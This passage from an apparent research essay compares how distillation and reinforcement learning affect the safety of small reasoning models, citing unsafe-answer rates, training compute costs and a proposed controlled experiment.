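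The choice of reward can matter more than any difference in the size comparison. Latif and colleagues tested three reinforcement-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B in addition to the maths and code versions discussed earlier. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts. The share was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% after training on a mixture, and 55.7% after training on general data. All of these models count as "reinforcement-trained", but a series built with one recipe could look very different from a series built with another.

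### Keeping the recipe the same

A developer can train every model in a distilled series on the same text, but it is harder to give every model the same reinforcement learning, because what each model learns depends on which of its own attempts succeed. SimpleRL-Zoo's average scores on six maths tests show how much the results can vary. The last two columns give the AIME score, averaged over 32 attempts.

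| Qwen2.5 model | Average before | Average after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| 7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| 14B | 43.2% | 56.8% | 3.4% | 14.2% |
| 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

The 1.5B model gained the most on the overall average, and only the 0.5B model gained much less than the others. On the hard AIME problems, the 0.5B and 1.5B models barely improved, while the 32B model gained almost 23 points. The two small models also became four to five times as likely to break a problem into smaller goals, whereas the 7B and 32B models already reasoned in a structured way and changed little.

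Zeng and colleagues found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the model. Mistral 7B, trained on the hardest set, wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate. The team therefore gave the 0.5B Qwen model medium problems and the larger ones hard problems. They also used simpler prompts for the two smallest Qwen models, and a KL penalty ten times as large for models above 14B as for the others. They describe the settings as the same for all models in the paper's introduction, but list these exceptions in its appendix. The KL penalty changes between the 14B and 32B models, the pair that would be most useful for comparison with R1-Distill.

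Other projects made similar adjustments. Hu and colleagues added a final 100 training steps for their 32B model only, using 13,000 problems it had usually failed. The Olmo 3 developers removed problems that their 7B model solved more than 62.5% of the time, then reused the filtered set for the 32B model because they lacked the time and computing power to repeat the filtering. During training, they skipped problems on which all of the 32B model's attempts earned the same reward, but the set had still been chosen to suit the 7B model.

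Researchers can use the same training settings for every size and risk teaching the small model almost nothing, or they can tune the settings for each size, in which case the models differ in training as well as size. Distillation has a milder version of this problem, since DeepSeek used different learning rates for its six distilled models.

Small models may also change in ways that accuracy scores don't show. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO raised a fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B model's AIME 2024 score only from 12.9% to 14.2%, but the share of responses in the required format rose from 61% to 85%, and the average response became 23% shorter. If a safety test counts unfinished answers as harmless, a model like this could be rated more dangerous only because it now finishes its answers.

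### What reinforcement learning costs

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours. Smaller models need fewer GPU hours, but the reduction is not proportional to their size. The Olmo 3 developers first needed 14 days on nine machines for one pass through the 7B model's data, and later needed only seven days on five machines. If each machine had eight GPUs, as is usual, the total fell from about 24,000 GPU hours to about 6,700.

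The 32B model was trained on 28 machines, and a typical step took about 1,000 seconds. Assuming eight GPUs per machine, 750 steps would have taken roughly 47,000 GPU hours. Training for 2,300 steps would have taken roughly 143,000, more than R1-Zero took, although R1-Zero has about twenty times as many parameters. Most of this time goes to generating responses rather than updating the model. In the 32B run, the processors updating the model spent three-quarters of their time waiting for responses.

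Some recipes use less compute. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per iteration, capped each at 8,192 tokens, and generally saw large gains within about 100 iterations. Hu and colleagues sampled the same number per step but trained their 32B model for 1,200 steps. They stress that this is about a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek used on the same base model, but step counts are a poor guide to total compute unless the two teams sampled similar numbers of responses per step.

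Training a student by distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, but the text it trains on must first be generated. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the generation of synthetic data for all three of Olmo 3's training stages at about 4.9 million GPU hours on an older type of processor. A developer can reuse such text for students of every size, whereas each reinforcement-trained model has to generate its own.

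### Where the distilled series is the right one to test

These costs help explain why so many small reasoning models are distilled. Alibaba distilled its lightweight Qwen3 models partly to avoid repeating four stages of training at every size. OpenThinker3, another 7B reasoning model, received only supervised fine-tuning. A company deciding whether to deploy a small distilled model needs to know *D*, and a series trained by reinforcement learning would be a poor substitute for a distilled series.

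There is also some evidence that the R1-Distill trend on plain requests extends to other distilled models. Latif and colleagues tested four small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. The share of unsafe answers was 52.8% at 0.6B, 40.8% at 1.7B, 18.9% at 4B and 20.0% at 8B. They compressed only the two larger models, to save memory, but this difference seems unlikely to explain a fall this large.

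The level of safety does not carry over in the same way between distilled models, even those of roughly the same size. On the Olmo 3 tests, OpenThinker3 scored 31.6, the 7B R1-Distill student 54.0 and Qwen3-8B 68.3. This 37-point range is almost four times the difference between the 7B and 32B students. Testing R1-Distill is therefore a fairly poor guide to how often another distilled model will give harmful answers.

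Many newer small models are neither purely distilled nor trained only with reinforcement learning, because developers now often distil a model first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards, as with Olmo 3 and Qwen3-VL. For these models, researchers can usefully study what reinforcement learning changes in a model that has already learned to reason by imitation, by comparing released checkpoints from before and after that stage. Olmo 3 provides such checkpoints at two sizes.

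### A small experiment that could settle the matter

Training the same starting models by both distillation and reinforcement learning would directly test whether distilled models can stand in for reinforcement-trained ones. The general Qwen2.5 base models at 1.5B, 7B and 14B would suit this test because they span a ninefold range of sizes and avoid the maths-specialised versions that complicate the R1-Distill series.

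Each model should first learn to refuse harmful requests, because otherwise neither method would have any refusal behaviour to damage. This stage has to be short. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 24B Mistral model on general instructions before reinforcement learning, ten steps of fine-tuning lowered its final maths average from 49.6% to 48.2%, but 200 steps lowered it to 38.9%. Ten steps covered 5,120 examples, which should be enough to teach refusal, since the R1-Distill students learned it readily.

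The team then trains two copies of each starting model on the same problems, one by distillation from a single teacher and the other by reasoning RL. The first version of the experiment includes no safety data and tests how training affects refusal as a side effect. The second adds the same harmful prompts to both methods to test whether they teach refusal equally well. On these prompts, the distilled model learns to imitate the teacher's responses, while the RL model receives a safety reward.

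Training runs differ by chance, so each needs repeating. Suppose repeated runs of the same training vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, and each size and method has *n* runs tested on *N* prompts. The quantity of interest is how much the gap between the two methods changes from the small model to the large one. This involves four averages, so its margin of error is about

±1.96 × 2 × √(*σ*²/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

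The margin is ±13 points with one run of each kind and ±9 with three, assuming refusal rates near 50%, 1,000 prompts and an invented *σ* of 3 points. Either margin would be small enough to tell whether reinforcement learning could cancel the 28.7-point rise in safe responses that Wang and colleagues found between the 1.5B and 14B students, but too large to establish a difference of 4 points.

The team should fix the length of the reinforcement learning in advance and test several checkpoints along the way, since Olmo 3's result changed so much between 750 and 2,300 steps. It should test every model on the same harmful prompts, harmless prompts and jailbreaks, and use the same judge. The results should list refusals, harmful answers and missing answers separately, because counting missing answers as safe can make a model look safer than it is. Latif and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B,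 a small reasoning model, completed an answer to only 63.8% of the prompts on one test. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

With three sizes, two methods and three runs of each, the first version takes 18 training runs, and dropping the 7B model cuts this to 12. Half of the runs in either version are distillation runs, which need relatively little compute. Most universities could not run the other half at the scale of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, but they might manage with a recipe as light as SimpleRL-Zoo's. Models trained with the light recipe would reason much less well than the distilled ones. Choosing a weaker teacher, or stopping the distillation early, would bring the two closer in ability and make their harmfulness scores easier to compare.
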